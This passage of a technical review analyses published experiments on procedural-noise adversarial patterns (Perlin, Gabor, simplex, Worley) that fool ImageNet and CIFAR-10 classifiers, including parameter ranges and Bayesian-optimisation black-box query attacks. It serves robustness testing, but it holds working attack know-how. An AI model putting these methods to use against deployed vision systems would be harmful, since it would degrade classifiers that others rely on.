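*Procedural Noise UAPs*, the public code repository for the papers by Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu, contains sample code and several notebooks. Two of the notebooks have sliders for the Gabor and Perlin noise parameters and show how the model's predictions change. Before comparing results with the published ones, a tester using this or any other code should generate one perturbation and inspect its values. The smallest and largest values show whether it uses the full perturbation budget. The share of values at the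 limit shows whether the pattern was scaled or clipped, and subtracting one channel from another shows whether it is grey. These checks are best done before adding the pattern to the photograph, because the second clipping, to the valid pixel range, can alter the pattern in very bright or dark areas.

### Parameter ranges

Co and colleagues had no theory to guide their choice of parameters, so for the 2018 draft they generated patterns over a grid of settings and inspected them visually. They kept the ranges that gave visible edges or curves and rejected patterns that were entirely smooth or very noisy. The table gives their ranges and the settings in the later studies, with Gabor parameters converted to periods and widths in pixels where necessary.

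| Study | Noise | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Co and colleagues, 2018 draft | Perlin | Cell width 20 to 160 pixels; 1 to 4 octaves; sine frequency 6 to 32 |
| Co and colleagues, 2018 draft | Gabor | Period 2 to 200 pixels; width 0.8 to 80 pixels; orientation 0 to π/2; 32, 64 or 96 points; sine frequency 4 to 26 |
| Co and colleagues, 2019 | Gabor | Period and width 1.5 to 9 pixels; orientation 0 to π; kernel size 23 pixels |
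| Yan and colleagues | Perlin | Cell width 60 pixels; 1 to 4 octaves; sine frequency 36 |
| Yan and colleagues | Gabor | Period and width 8 pixels; orientation 0.79 (about 45°); kernel size 23 pixels |
| Yan and colleagues | Simplex | Step 40 pixels for ImageNet, 4 for CIFAR-10 |
| Yan and colleagues | Worley | 50 or 100 points |

Orientations from 0 to π cover every direction a set of stripes can have, because rotating stripes by π leaves them unchanged. In the 2018 draft, orientations went only up to π/2, so the Gabor stripes could slope along one diagonal but not the other. Yan and colleagues used a sine frequency of 36 for Perlin noise, slightly above the draft's range. They also fixed most of their Perlin and Gabor settings, whereas Co and colleagues had varied them.

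For tests with random parameters, it also matters whether the program draws a frequency or a period. The draft specifies Perlin noise by frequency, from 1/160 to 1/20 of a cell per pixel. If a program draws evenly from that range, half of the patterns have cells narrower than 36 pixels. If it instead draws the cell width evenly over the same range, 20 to 160 pixels, half have cells narrower than 90 pixels. The first program tests finer patterns overall, so the two programs' average error rates can differ even on the same model.

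The draft's ranges apply to images of 299 × 299 pixels, and Co and colleagues note that suitable values depend on the image size. A Perlin cell 60 pixels wide fits about five times across such an image but is wider than a whole CIFAR-10 picture. If a program resizes photographs before passing them to the model, the tester should add the noise after resizing, because resizing changes the width of the bands and can blur away the finest ones.

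## Testing image classifiers with randomly drawn patterns

In the simplest test with procedural noise, the tester draws parameters and seeds at random, without any search or feedback from the model, then adds each pattern to the same photographs and counts the errors. Co and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind for the final version of their 2018 paper. They tested each of 5,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set with 1,000 Gabor patterns, 1,000 Perlin patterns and 10,000 random-sign patterns, all at ε = 16, for a total of 60 million combinations of image and pattern per network. Four of their five convolutional networks had ordinary training: VGG-19, ResNet-50, Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2. The figures below exclude the fifth, which had adversarial training as a defence.

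The table shows how the universal evasion rates on Inception v3 were distributed. This network misclassifies 22.3% of the unaltered images.

| Percentile of patterns | Random signs | Gabor | Perlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 26.0% | 24.7% | 26.4% |
| 25th | 26.8% | 39.9% | 47.2% |
| Median | 27.0% | 49.1% | 57.7% |
| 75th | 27.1% | 53.3% | 63.7% |
| Maximum | 27.9% | 61.8% | 73.2% |

The network therefore misclassified more than half of the images under a typical Perlin pattern, which was drawn without any knowledge of the network. It already misclassified 22.3% of the images without a pattern. Assuming those images stay misclassified, the median Perlin pattern caused errors on about 46% of the images that the network had classified correctly, compared with 34% for the median Gabor pattern and 6% for the median random-sign pattern.

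The weakest Gabor pattern did less damage than any of the 10,000 random-sign patterns, so a pattern is not harmful just because a procedural noise function produced it. The Gabor rates also tended to form two clusters, one high and one low, most clearly on Inception-ResNet v2. On VGG-19, about 12% of the Gabor patterns had rates near 80%. When there are two clusters, the median can fall between them, where few patterns lie, so a tester should look at the histogram too.

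A single pattern is a weak test because the results vary so widely. One Perlin draw on Inception v3 has a one in four chance of scoring below 47.2% and the same chance of scoring above 63.7%. Judging by these quartiles, the median of a hundred draws would usually fall within about three percentage points of the true median. The choice of images matters less, since a random sample of 5,000 gives an error rate accurate to about 1.4 points.

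### One pattern for all images, or the best of 1,000 for each

According to the abstract of the 2018 paper, a single pattern can fool a model on up to 90% of the dataset. According to the introduction, the attacks can fool classifiers on up to 98.3% of inputs. The 98.3% is an input-specific evasion rate, meaning the share of images on which at least one of the 1,000 Perlin patterns caused an error.

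The next table gives these best-of-many rates. The first number in each pair is the share of images for which at least one pattern moved the correct label out of first place, and the second is the share for which at least one pattern moved it out of the top five.

| Network | Unaltered images | Random signs, 10,000 tries | Gabor, 1,000 tries | Perlin, 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 29.4% / 9.5% | 57.1% / 28.0% | 97.7% / 90.2% | 98.3% / 92.6% |
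| ResNet-50 | 25.9% / 8.4% | 55.7% / 29.5% | 96.2% / 82.5% | 96.3% / 85.3% |
| Inception v3 | 22.3% / 6.3% | 46.8% / 18.0% | 89.2% / 66.9% | 93.6% / 79.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 20.1% / 4.5% | 38.7% / 13.2% | 81.1% / 56.3% | 87.0% / 66.4% |

The same 5 million classifications give three different figures for Perlin noise on Inception v3: 57.7%, 73.2% and 93.6%. The median, 57.7%, applies to an attacker who draws one pattern without testing it and applies it to every image, for instance by sticking a patterned film over a camera. The maximum, 73.2%, applies to an attacker who can first test 1,000 patterns on many labelled images and keep the best. Reaching 93.6% requires trying up to 1,000 patterns on each image and seeing the predicted label every time. Comparing a best-of-1,000 rate for one attack with a single-pattern rate for another gives almost no information about which is stronger.

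On VGG-19, at least one Perlin pattern pushed the correct label out of the top five for 92.6% of the images, a larger drop than in the tabby cat example, where the correct label fell only to second place. The gap between top-one and top-five results is wider on Inception-ResNet v2, where the correct label lost first place for 87.0% of images but left the top five for only 66.4%.

### Gabor noise at a smaller budget

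Co and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in 2019 with Gabor noise alone. They again used 5,000 ImageNet images and 1,000 Gabor patterns, but with a budget of 12 instead of 16 and only 1,000 random-sign patterns. They also counted changed predictions instead of wrong ones.

| Network | Gabor, 1st quartile | Gabor, median | Gabor, 3rd quartile | Random signs, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 32.8% | 34.9% | 36.9% | 13.2% |
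| ResNet-50 | 44.3% | 46.8% | 50.1% | 25.8% |
| VGG-19 | 49.3% | 55.5% | 61.5% | 21.0% |

Even at this budget, three quarters of the Gabor patterns each changed about half or more of VGG-19's predictions. The rates on Inception v3 are lower than in the 2018 experiment, as expected from the smaller budget and the different way of counting. They also vary much less, with the middle half of the patterns spanning 4 points, compared with 13 for Gabor noise in 2018. The researchers drew the stripe period from a narrow range, 1.5 to 9 pixels, which probably explains most of this difference.

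The 2019 study also measured how much the patterns changed the output probabilities. For the median Gabor pattern, the largest change in any class probability averaged 31.8 percentage points on Inception v3, 37.7 on ResNet-50 and 39.1 on VGG-19. The ResNet-50 and VGG-19 figures are nearly equal, but VGG-19 changed its label noticeably more often, perhaps because the probabilities of its top two classes tend to be closer.

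### Sensitive and insensitive images

The best-of-1,000 rates, though high, are surprisingly low given the single-pattern rates. If each Perlin pattern had a 57.7% chance of causing an error on Inception v3, independently for every image and pattern, ten patterns would be enough to cause an error on all but about one of the 5,000 images. In fact, about 320 images produced no error with any of the 1,000 patterns.

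The errors are far from independent, since the same images fail under many different patterns. Co and colleagues calculated, for each image, the share of patterns that cause an error. On every network and for both kinds of noise, one group of images failed under nearly all patterns and another failed under almost none, with the rest spread fairly evenly between them. The less affected networks had more images in the second group.

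Co and colleagues measured this split for Gabor noise in a 2019 study. On Inception v3, a quarter of the images changed label under at most 0.3% of the patterns, or 3 out of 1,000, while another quarter did so under at least 65.6%. The corresponding quartiles were 7.0% and 84.6% for ResNet-50 and 18.4% and 90.0% for VGG-19. With random signs, about 60% of images hardly ever changed label on any of the three networks, but on ResNet-50 a quarter of the images did so under more than half of the patterns.

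Whether an image is misclassified depends more on the image than on the type of noise. In the 2018 experiment, images' sensitivities to Gabor and Perlin noise had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.92 on the same network. Sensitivity was also correlated between networks, at 0.79 or higher among the Inception models and 0.56 to 0.81 when one of the two networks was VGG-19 or ResNet-50. A tester who uses a few dozen hand-picked photographs could therefore get almost any result, and adding more patterns or a second type of noise would not correct this. The test images have to be a random sample of those the system will process in use.

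### Transfer of one pattern between networks

A pattern that works well on one network usually works well on the others. In an example from Co and colleagues, one Perlin pattern left VGG-19 wrong on 86.7% of images, ResNet-50 on 77.4%, Inception v3 on 73.2% and Inception-ResNet v2 on 58.2%. The 73.2% is also the maximum in the table for Inception v3, so this pattern was exceptional. Part of the ranking reflects the networks' ordinary errors, which the universal evasion rate includes. Subtracting those errors leaves increases of 57, 52, 51 and 38 percentage points, in the same order.

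Across all the patterns, the rates on any two networks had a correlation of at least 0.80, so a tester can reasonably screen patterns on their own network before trying them on one that charges for each query. However, the evidence covers only convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Co and colleagues say the shared training data and similar components are the likely reason the patterns transfer. Two of the four networks take images of 299 × 299 pixels and the others take 224 × 224, so anyone repeating the test has to decide whether to crop the pattern, resize it or generate it again at the new size.

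In the 2019 study, strong patterns lost more of their advantage when transferred to other networks. The ten Gabor patterns that worked best on VGG-19 changed between 69.7% and 71.4% of its predictions, compared with 50.7% to 53.4% of ResNet-50's and 37.9% to 39.4% of Inception v3's. Even the weakest of the ten was above the third quartile for each network, but only by about a percentage point on ResNet-50 and Inception v3.

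### Which parameters matter

Only a few of the noise parameters matter much when choosing ranges. Co and colleagues calculated the linear correlation between each parameter and the universal evasion rate. For Gabor noise, the kernel width, orientation and isotropy hardly mattered, with correlations of at most 0.16. The stripe period had a correlation of at least 0.52 on every network, with longer periods giving higher evasion rates. For Perlin noise, the cell widths mattered little (at most 0.25). Evasion rates tended to be somewhat lower for patterns with more octaves and were clearly higher for those with a higher sine frequency.

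Perlin patterns were therefore most effective at high frequency and Gabor patterns at low frequency, where "frequency" means how often edges follow one another across the image. The researchers conclude that the two noises have notably different characteristics, but the ranges they sampled may also have contributed. The paper gives the image's side length as the upper limit for the Perlin cell width T, the Perlin sine frequency φ and the Gabor period. If T and φ are drawn uniformly from 0 to 299, three out of four Perlin patterns have bands near a grid point that are too narrow for the pixels to show. Many of the "high-frequency" Perlin patterns would then be partly speckle, with clear bands only where the underlying noise is nearly flat.

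The Gabor range, by contrast, consists mostly of long periods. When the period is drawn evenly up to 299 pixels, only 3% of the patterns have periods below 9 pixels, the upper limit in the 2019 study. The 2018 correlation therefore mainly reflects differences between long and very long periods. Short periods can also work, since some of the strongest patterns in the 2019 study had them, if their settings are interpreted as widths and periods in pixels.

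| Network | Kernel width | Orientation | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 4.78 | 104° | 2.93 |
| Inception v3 | 7.92 | 106° | 3.12 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.69 | 58° | 8.45 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.10 | 114° | 3.46 |
| VGG-19 | 6.29 | 63° | 4.86 |

Within the 2019 range, the period correlated weakly with the results on Inception v3 and apparently not at all with those on ResNet-50. Co and colleagues also report that patterns with λ below 0.3 had less effect than average. Their range started at 1.5, so they may have meant 3. The two experiments used different budgets and measures, and they don't show whether short or long periods are more damaging. A tester can cover both by sampling the period uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many patterns fall between 3 and 30 pixels as between 30 and 300.

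A linear correlation also misses effects that peak in the middle of a parameter's range, and it considers each parameter separately, a limitation the 2018 paper acknowledges. The correlations are good enough to choose which parameters to vary, but not to predict the best setting.

### The labels that errors fall on

Co and colleagues expected patterns to push images toward classes with a similar texture, but found that only a few did. For each pattern, they identified the wrong label it caused most often. This label accounted for at most 9% of the images for about 90% of the Gabor patterns, and at most 10% for about 80% of the Perlin patterns.

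The strongest Gabor pattern on Inception v3 had an evasion rate of 61.8%. The network classified 37.8% of the affected images, or roughly 23% of the whole test set, as "window screen". Another Gabor pattern had an evasion rate of 58.9%, but its most common label, "quilt", accounted for only 6.0% of the affected images. Perlin noise often led to the label "brain coral", and "maze" and "shower curtain" were also common. No label was consistently the most common for Gabor noise across the networks.

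The researchers conclude that Gabor noise is the more indiscriminate of the two, but its errors are still uneven. An even spread over ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give each about 0.1% of the errors, yet "quilt" received about 6% from a pattern chosen to illustrate the lack of a preference. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label could succeed with "window screen" or "brain coral" on some images, but would be unlikely to succeed with most other classes. It is useful for testers to record the wrong labels as well as the error rate, since a system in which noise turns every label into "window screen" is easier to monitor than one whose errors are spread over a thousand classes.

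### Simplex and Worley noise

Yan and colleagues tested their two additions, simplex and Worley noise, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. They used one setting for each variant instead of drawing parameters at random. One ImageNet network, which the paper calls NAS, has an architecture found by automated search. SENet, tested on CIFAR-10, uses attention to reweight its feature channels. The table gives universal evasion rates at their largest perturbation budget, about 12 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

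| Images and network | Simplex, 2D | Simplex, 3D | Simplex, 4D | Worley, 50 points | Worley, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 49.4% | 49.0% | 50.7% | 59.3% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 58.5% | 59.4% | 61.2% | 63.3% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 54.1% | 53.5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| ImageNet, NAS | 35.1% | 35.1% | 36.2% | 39.6% | 41.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | 34.6% | 34.9% | 37.4% | 32.4% | 35.3% |
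| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 34.6% | 34.9% | 37.4% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 35.6% | 35.3% | 39.0% | 34.0% | 37.0% |
| CIFAR-10, SENet | 19.9% | 20.4% | 21.9% | 17.2% | 20.2% |

Worley noise caused higher error rates than simplex noise on every ImageNet network. Yan and colleagues report that simplex noise was more effective on CIFAR-10, but only four-dimensional simplex noise consistently outperformed Worley noise with 100 points. They suggest that SENet's attention mechanism may explain its low error rates, but this is hard to judge from one network.

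Some of the CIFAR-10 numbers also look like a copying mistake. The three simplex rates for Network-in-Network match those for VGG-19 to four decimal places, although the two networks' Worley rates differ. On ImageNet, when the budget for VGG-19 fell from 0.0465 to 0.04, the rates for four-dimensional simplex and 100-point Worley noise both dropped by exactly 6.08 percentage points, though that could be a coincidence.

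### Does simplex noise beat Perlin noise?

Yan and colleagues say that their two methods surpass the earlier procedural attacks on both datasets, but another experiment in the same paper contradicts this for simplex noise on ImageNet. They also used the RealSafe benchmark to compare defences against the noises, and included an undefended Inception v3 for reference. The benchmark results are accuracies, converted here into error rates.

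| Noise on undefended Inception v3 | Attack experiment | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | plotted only | 22.0% |
| Salt-and-pepper | plotted only | 22.8% |
| Simplex, 2D | 49.4% | 27.1% |
| Simplex, 3D | 49.0% | 27.3% |
| Simplex, 4D | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| Gabor | plotted only | 42.2% |
| Perlin | plotted only | 46.6% |
| Worley, 50 points | 59.3% | 67.1% |
| Worley, 100 points | 63.4% | 67.7% |

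In the benchmark, simplex noise lowers accuracy only about five points more than Gaussian noise does, and nearly twenty points less than Perlin noise. A misprint is unlikely, because versions of the network that first compress, coarsen or resize the image also keep 68% to 71% accuracy under simplex noise. The paper does not explain why this result differs from the attack experiment, which ran in Keras, while the benchmark used other pre-trained models in TensorFlow and PyTorch. A general difference in models or image preparation should have weakened Worley noise too, but Worley noise caused more errors in the benchmark. A difference in scaling is a more likely cause. Raw simplex values are tiny, so if the attack code stretched them to the full budget and the benchmark code did so only partly, simplex noise alone would be weaker in the benchmark. This is a guess that rerunning the published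 code could check.

On CIFAR-10, simplex noise did cause the most errors in the benchmark. An undefended ResNet-56 had error rates of 49% to 52% with simplex noise, 44% to 48% with Worley noise, 37% with Perlin noise and 24% with Gabor noise. But the researchers reduced the simplex step to suit the small images. A fair comparison would also adapt the Perlin noise, whose 60-pixel cells are wider than the whole image, but they describe no such change.

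Comparing the noise families would also require more than one setting per family. On Inception v3, the Perlin patterns of Co and colleagues ranged from 26.4% to 73.2%, a far larger spread than most of the differences between families in these tables, so Perlin noise could rank above or below simplex noise depending on the setting. Later work still commonly uses single settings. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025), for example, uses one Perlin configuration throughout. There is some evidence on CIFAR-10 that simplex noise is stronger than Perlin noise, but no reliable evidence on ImageNet. The result for Worley noise is firmer because it did much better than simplex noise on Inception v3 in both experiments, and Yan and colleagues found that the number of points made little difference.

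### Smooth Perlin noise does much less

The low simplex figure is plausible, since the simplex noise Yan and colleagues used has broad, soft blobs and no sine colour map. Experiments with artificial fog suggest that such smooth patterns are fairly harmless even when strong. Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, made fog from six octaves of Perlin noise, halving the amplitude at each octave, and blended it into aerial photographs. Before optimising the fog, they measured its effect on eight convolutional networks trained to classify land use. When fog made up 60% of the blend, most of the networks kept more than 90% of their original accuracy, and accuracy fell sharply only in thicker fog.

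At 60%, fog can brighten a black pixel by up to 153 grey levels, nearly ten times the limit of 16 in the ImageNet experiments. The comparison is loose, because the networks tested with fog distinguished only 21 or 44 classes, and a person would notice the fog immediately. Still, it fits the finding that Perlin noise does the most damage when the sine map turns it into many narrow bands. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) likewise treats random Perlin clouds as unusable for an attack until an optimiser has adjusted them. If a model seems robust when tested with a library's default Perlin function, the test may have shown only that the model tolerates fog.

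### Vision transformers and vision-language models

All of these results come from convolutional networks. There appears to be no published test from 2024 to 2026 of randomly drawn procedural noise, with a small perturbation budget, on vision transformers, on models like CLIP that match images with text, or on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Transformers divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, so there is no strong reason to assume they respond to the same patterns as convolutional networks.

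The closest evidence concerns other kinds of image damage. *Do Vision-Language Foundational models show Robust Visual Perception?* (2024) tested CLIP and the related models CoCa and BLIP2 on images with snow, fog, motion blur and Gaussian noise. CLIP built on a convolutional ResNet lost considerably more accuracy than the transformer-based models. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which transformers often degraded less than ResNets, and examines which design choices help under Gaussian noise.

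*VLM-RobustBench* by Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) is the broadest test of vision-language models, and it tests 11 models on 49 kinds of image alteration. Four of these are noise (Gaussian, shot, speckle and salt-and-pepper), and all four alter each pixel independently. None is Perlin, simplex, Gabor or Worley noise. *RECAP* (October 2026) still checked robustness with Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, missing patches and pasted icons.

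Good results on such tests do not establish that a model would withstand patterned noise. In the benchmark of Yan and colleagues, Inception v3 was 78% accurate under Gaussian noise but only about 32% accurate under Worley noise. In tests of current models by Saxena and colleagues, how bad an image looked was likewise a poor guide to how many questions the models got wrong. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, a severe loss of brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, but a mild glass-blur effect that displaces pixels locally lowered it by 8.1. Enlarging the image or distorting it elastically lowered accuracy by up to 34 points.

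The experiment of Co and colleagues would be easy to repeat on a newer classifier, but a vision-language model needs one more baseline, because it can answer some questions without looking at the picture. Saxena and colleagues measured this by removing the image. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, answered 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with the image and about 42% without it, so a pattern that made the image completely useless would still leave it right on roughly two questions in five. They therefore divide the loss of accuracy by the benefit of having the image:

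relative corruption error = (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on altered images) / (accuracy on clean images − accuracy without images)

If a Perlin pattern lowered this model's accuracy by 12 points, the relative error would be 12/48.2, or about 25%. On the harder MMMU-Pro questions, the image raises accuracy by only 7 to 17 points, depending on the model, so noise can remove little accuracy and a small drop would be weak evidence of robustness.

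## Searching for effective patterns with few queries

A search that uses the model's answers to choose each new pattern should need fewer queries than drawing 1,000 patterns at random. In the final version of their 2018 paper, Co and colleagues tried such a search on Inception v3 at ε = 16 and reported that it needed about a hundredth of the queries of an existing black-box attack. But they compared the two attacks under different query limits, and newer pixel attacks have since narrowed the gap.

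### Why four parameters are cheap to search

Perlin noise has four parameters (two cell widths, the number of octaves and the sine frequency), each bounded above and below. Trying ten settings for each parameter gives 10,000 combinations, few enough to test one by one. A pixel attack on Inception v3 has 2²⁶⁸²⁰³ combinations even if every value can only be +ε or −ε. Estimating a gradient with two queries per variable takes 8 queries for Perlin noise and 536,406 for the pixel attack.

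A small search space is useful only if it contains effective patterns. A typical random Perlin pattern makes Inception v3 misclassify about 46% of the images it otherwise classifies correctly, so for many images the search ends at the first query.

The random seed is not one of the four parameters. Keeping it fixed simplifies the search, because a new seed for every query would add random variation that the search would have to average out.

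### Bayesian optimisation step by step

Co and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, a method for minimising a quantity that is expensive to measure. It builds a statistical model of the results so far, separate from the network under attack, and uses it to decide what to try next. Let x be a setting of the noise parameters and g(x) the quantity to minimise, such as the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The search then runs as a loop:

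1. Query the network with one or more initial settings and record the results.
2. Fit the statistical model, which predicts g for every untried setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Score the untried settings by how much improvement each one promises.
4. Query the network with the highest-scoring setting, add the result to the record and return to step 2.

An attack on a single image stops as soon as the label changes or the queries run out.

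The statistical model is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown values of g as jointly normally distributed. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two settings are correlated. Co and colleagues used the Matérn 5/2 kernel:

k(x, x′) = (1 + √5·r/ℓ + 5r²/(3ℓ²)) · exp(−√5·r/ℓ)

Here r is the distance between the two settings and ℓ is the length-scale. The correlation is 1 at distance zero, 0.52 at ℓ and 0.14 at 2ℓ, so each query mostly affects predictions about similar patterns. Using this kernel means assuming that g is twice differentiable.

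Let X be the list of settings tried so far, y their results, K the matrix of kernel values between them and σ² the variance of any noise in the results. With a prior mean m, the prediction for a new setting x has the mean and variance

μ(x) = m(x) + k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m(X))

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(X, x)

The paper's formula for the mean omits the term k(x, X) and has a minus sign in place of the first plus. The standard version above is the correct one to implement. Without k(x, X), the correction would be a list of numbers, one per earlier query, and would not depend on how close x is to any of those queries.

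The score in step 3 is the expected improvement. If g_best is the lowest value found so far, then

γ = (g_best − μ(x))/s(x)

EI(x) = s(x) · (γΦ(γ) + φ(γ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The score is high where the model predicts a low value and also where it is very unsure. Co and colleagues considered another score, the upper confidence bound, but chose expected improvement because most studies had found it better behaved.

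For example, suppose a single parameter is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the correct label is left with a probability of 0.70 when the parameter is 0.2 and 0.40 when it is 0.6. The values in the table come from standardising these two probabilities and then fitting the model with ℓ = 0.4 and no measurement noise.

| Candidate setting | Predicted probability | Uncertainty, s | Expected improvement |
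|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.047 | under 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.080 | 0.044 |
| 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.125 | 0.037 |

Of these four, the search would try 0.80 next. Its predicted probability is almost the same as at 0.65, but the prediction is less certain, so the true value could be much lower. Even 1.00 scores better than 0.65, although its predicted probability is worse than the best result so far.

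Co and colleagues set the prior mean to zero. This suits standardised results, but with raw probabilities it would predict near-certain success in every unsearched region. For attacks on single images, they also used an approximation called a sparse Gaussian process, because the computation needed for the exact version grows with the cube of the number of queries.

### Searching for one pattern that works on all images

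To find a universal pattern, the tester searches for the noise setting with the highest evasion rate on a small set of training images, then applies the resulting pattern to other images. The search needs only the model's top label. Co and colleagues used between 50 and 500 training images and tested the resulting patterns on the 5,000 images from their random-draw experiment. They compared Bayesian optimisation with L-BFGS, a standard method that follows estimated gradients and restarts from a random point when it gets stuck. Each table cell gives the evasion rate on the training images, then on the 5,000 test images.

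| Training images | Perlin, Bayesian | Perlin, L-BFGS | Gabor, Bayesian | Gabor, L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.0% / 71.4% | 74.0% / 69.9% | 64.0% / 57.6% | 58.0% / 51.6% |
| 125 | 77.6% / 70.2% | 76.0% / 71.5% | 64.6% / 58.0% | 58.4% / 54.6% |
| 250 | 71.6% / 71.2% | 71.2% / 69.7% | 60.0% / 58.4% | 58.8% / 56.0% |
| 500 | 75.0% / 72.9% | 73.4% / 70.8% | 64.8% / 62.4% | 59.8% / 58.0% |

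A search using fifty images found a Perlin pattern that worked on 71.4% of the other images. The success rate on the fifty training images overestimated this, as expected when a search picks the best of many scores on so few images. Testers should therefore always report the rate on images the search did not use.

For Perlin noise, the search gained little over choosing the best of many random patterns. Bayesian optimisation always matched the top 2% of 1,000 random Perlin patterns, which had evasion rates of at least 70.2%, with the best at about 73%. But 100 random draws have an 87% chance of including at least one pattern from the top 2%, and the search took up to 100 evaluations to converge. Bayesian optimisation helped more with Gabor noise, where the search with 500 images slightly exceeded the best of 1,000 random patterns (61.8%).

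The paper counts one pass over the whole training set as a single query, so a hundred queries take 5,000 requests to the model with 50 training images and 50,000 with 500. The tester can then apply the resulting pattern to any number of images without further queries.

### Searching separately for each image

To attack a single image, Co and colleagues minimised the probability of the correct label. This requires the model's output probabilities, because the top label alone stays the same until the attack succeeds and so can't guide the search. Choosing patterns at random requires only the top label.

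The success rates in the next table exclude images that the model misclassified before the attack. The published averages count only queries from successful attacks, so the last column adds those from failed attacks, assuming that each one reached its query limit. The table also includes the bandit attack, the pixel attack that the hundredfold claim refers to.

| Attack on Inception v3, ε = 16 | Query limit | Success | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, all images |
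|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin, Bayesian | 100 | 91.6% | 7.0 | 15 |
| Perlin, Bayesian | 1,000 | 92.8% | 8.4 | 80 |
| Perlin, L-BFGS | 100 | 71.7% | 19.8 | 42 |
| Perlin, L-BFGS | 1,000 | 86.5% | 70.1 | 196 |
| Perlin, random | 1,000 | 91.6% | 36.3 | 117 |
| Bandit attack | 100 | 36.7% | 29.0 | 74 |
| Bandit attack | 1,000 | 73.6% | 224 | 429 |
| Bandit attack | 10,000 | 96.9% | 888 | 1,170 |

Bayesian optimisation with at most 100 queries per image matched the success rate of 1,000 random patterns. Raising the limit to 1,000 queries added only 1.2 percentage points. Co and colleagues concluded that the narrow range of patterns, rather than the search, probably limits the success rate. A tester would do better to stop at 100 queries and try a different kind of attack on the remaining images.

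Co and colleagues report that Bayesian optimisation needs about a fifth as many queries as random choice, 7.0 compared with 36.3. When both methods have a limit of 1,000 queries, the reduction is 4.3-fold, and when failures are counted, Bayesian optimisation uses only about a third fewer queries. The average for random choice comes mostly from a minority of images that few patterns fool. Co and colleagues calculated it by dividing 1,000 by the number of patterns that fooled each image, so an image fooled by 500 patterns adds 2 queries to the sum and an image fooled by only one adds 1,000.

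L-BFGS did worst among the Perlin searches because it wasted queries in poor regions and had to restart. Its gradient estimates may also have been less accurate because the number of octaves is a whole number, so a small change to it has no effect.

Under a limit of 100 queries, Gabor noise probably had a success rate of 83.1%, with 9.8 queries on average. That rate comes from the paper's table. The text gives 78.3% in one place but puts the rate above 83% elsewhere. With a limit of 1,000, Bayesian optimisation reached 83.6%, while 1,000 random Gabor patterns reached 86.1%. A search that concentrates on one promising region can miss isolated settings elsewhere. L-BFGS needed the fewest queries per success with Gabor noise, 6.0 on average, but it succeeded on only 44.7% of images. Its average is low because it solved the easy images quickly and failed on the rest, which the average leaves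 out.

### Where the hundredfold figure comes from

The bandit attack comes from *Prior Convictions* (2018), which treats black-box attacks as a problem of estimating the gradient from queries. The attack needs fewer queries because it assumes that the gradient changes little from one step to the next and that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. It still has to search a far larger space than that of the four noise parameters.

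The hundredfold claim compares the noise search's average of 8.4 queries, at a 92.8% success rate, with the bandit attack's 888, at 96.9%. The bandit attack had a limit of 10,000 queries, against 1,000 for the noise search, so it could continue with difficult images, which raised its average. With both limits at 1,000, the ratio of the averages is about 27, and the success rates are 92.8% for the noise search and 73.6% for the bandit attack. With both at 100, the ratio is only about 4, although the noise search has its largest lead in success there (91.6% against 36.7%), so the ratio is a poor measure of efficiency. Counting failures, as in the table, the noise search used about a fifth as many queries per image as the bandit attack at either limit and fooled many more images.

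In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) found that the original code for the bandit attack also had a bug. The code chose its test images using a network without the usual standardisation of pixel values. Fixing this lowered the average number of queries on Inception v3 from 1,117 to 957, and the failure rate on a version of VGG-16 from 8.4% to 2.0%. Co and colleagues do not report whether the bug affected their run.

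### Perlin noise as a guide for other attacks

Procedural noise can also speed up an attack that still searches the whole pixel space. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, used it to improve the boundary attack, which uses only the model's final label. The boundary attack starts with an image that already has the wrong label and moves it toward the original photograph. At each step it moves sideways in a random direction, then slightly closer to the photograph, and keeps the move only if the label is still wrong. The standard version draws the sideways direction independently for every pixel, while *Guessing Smart* draws it from Perlin noise, shuffling the noise function's table of random numbers each time. Because many such steps add up, the final perturbation need not be a Perlin pattern, and the attack isn't limited to the patterns that four parameters can produce.

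The first test of the noise used random guessing, in a 2018 competition between attacks and robust classifiers. The images were 64 × 64 pixels, and each attack had 1,000 queries per image. The program added random patterns with a set ℓ2 norm (the square root of the summed squared changes) and reduced that norm whenever a pattern fooled the classifier. Against the five best defences, the median norm fell from 11.15 with independent pixel noise to 4.28 with Perlin noise, a reduction of 62% (given as 63% in the paper's text). This crude attack placed in the top ten of the untargeted track. In the boundary attack, which aimed for a chosen wrong label, Perlin noise lowered the median norm by 25%, from 20.2 to 15.1.

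To measure the effect on success rates, they attacked Inception v3 on ImageNet with 15,000 queries per image and a random target label. They counted an attack as successful if the ℓ2 norm fell below 25.89.

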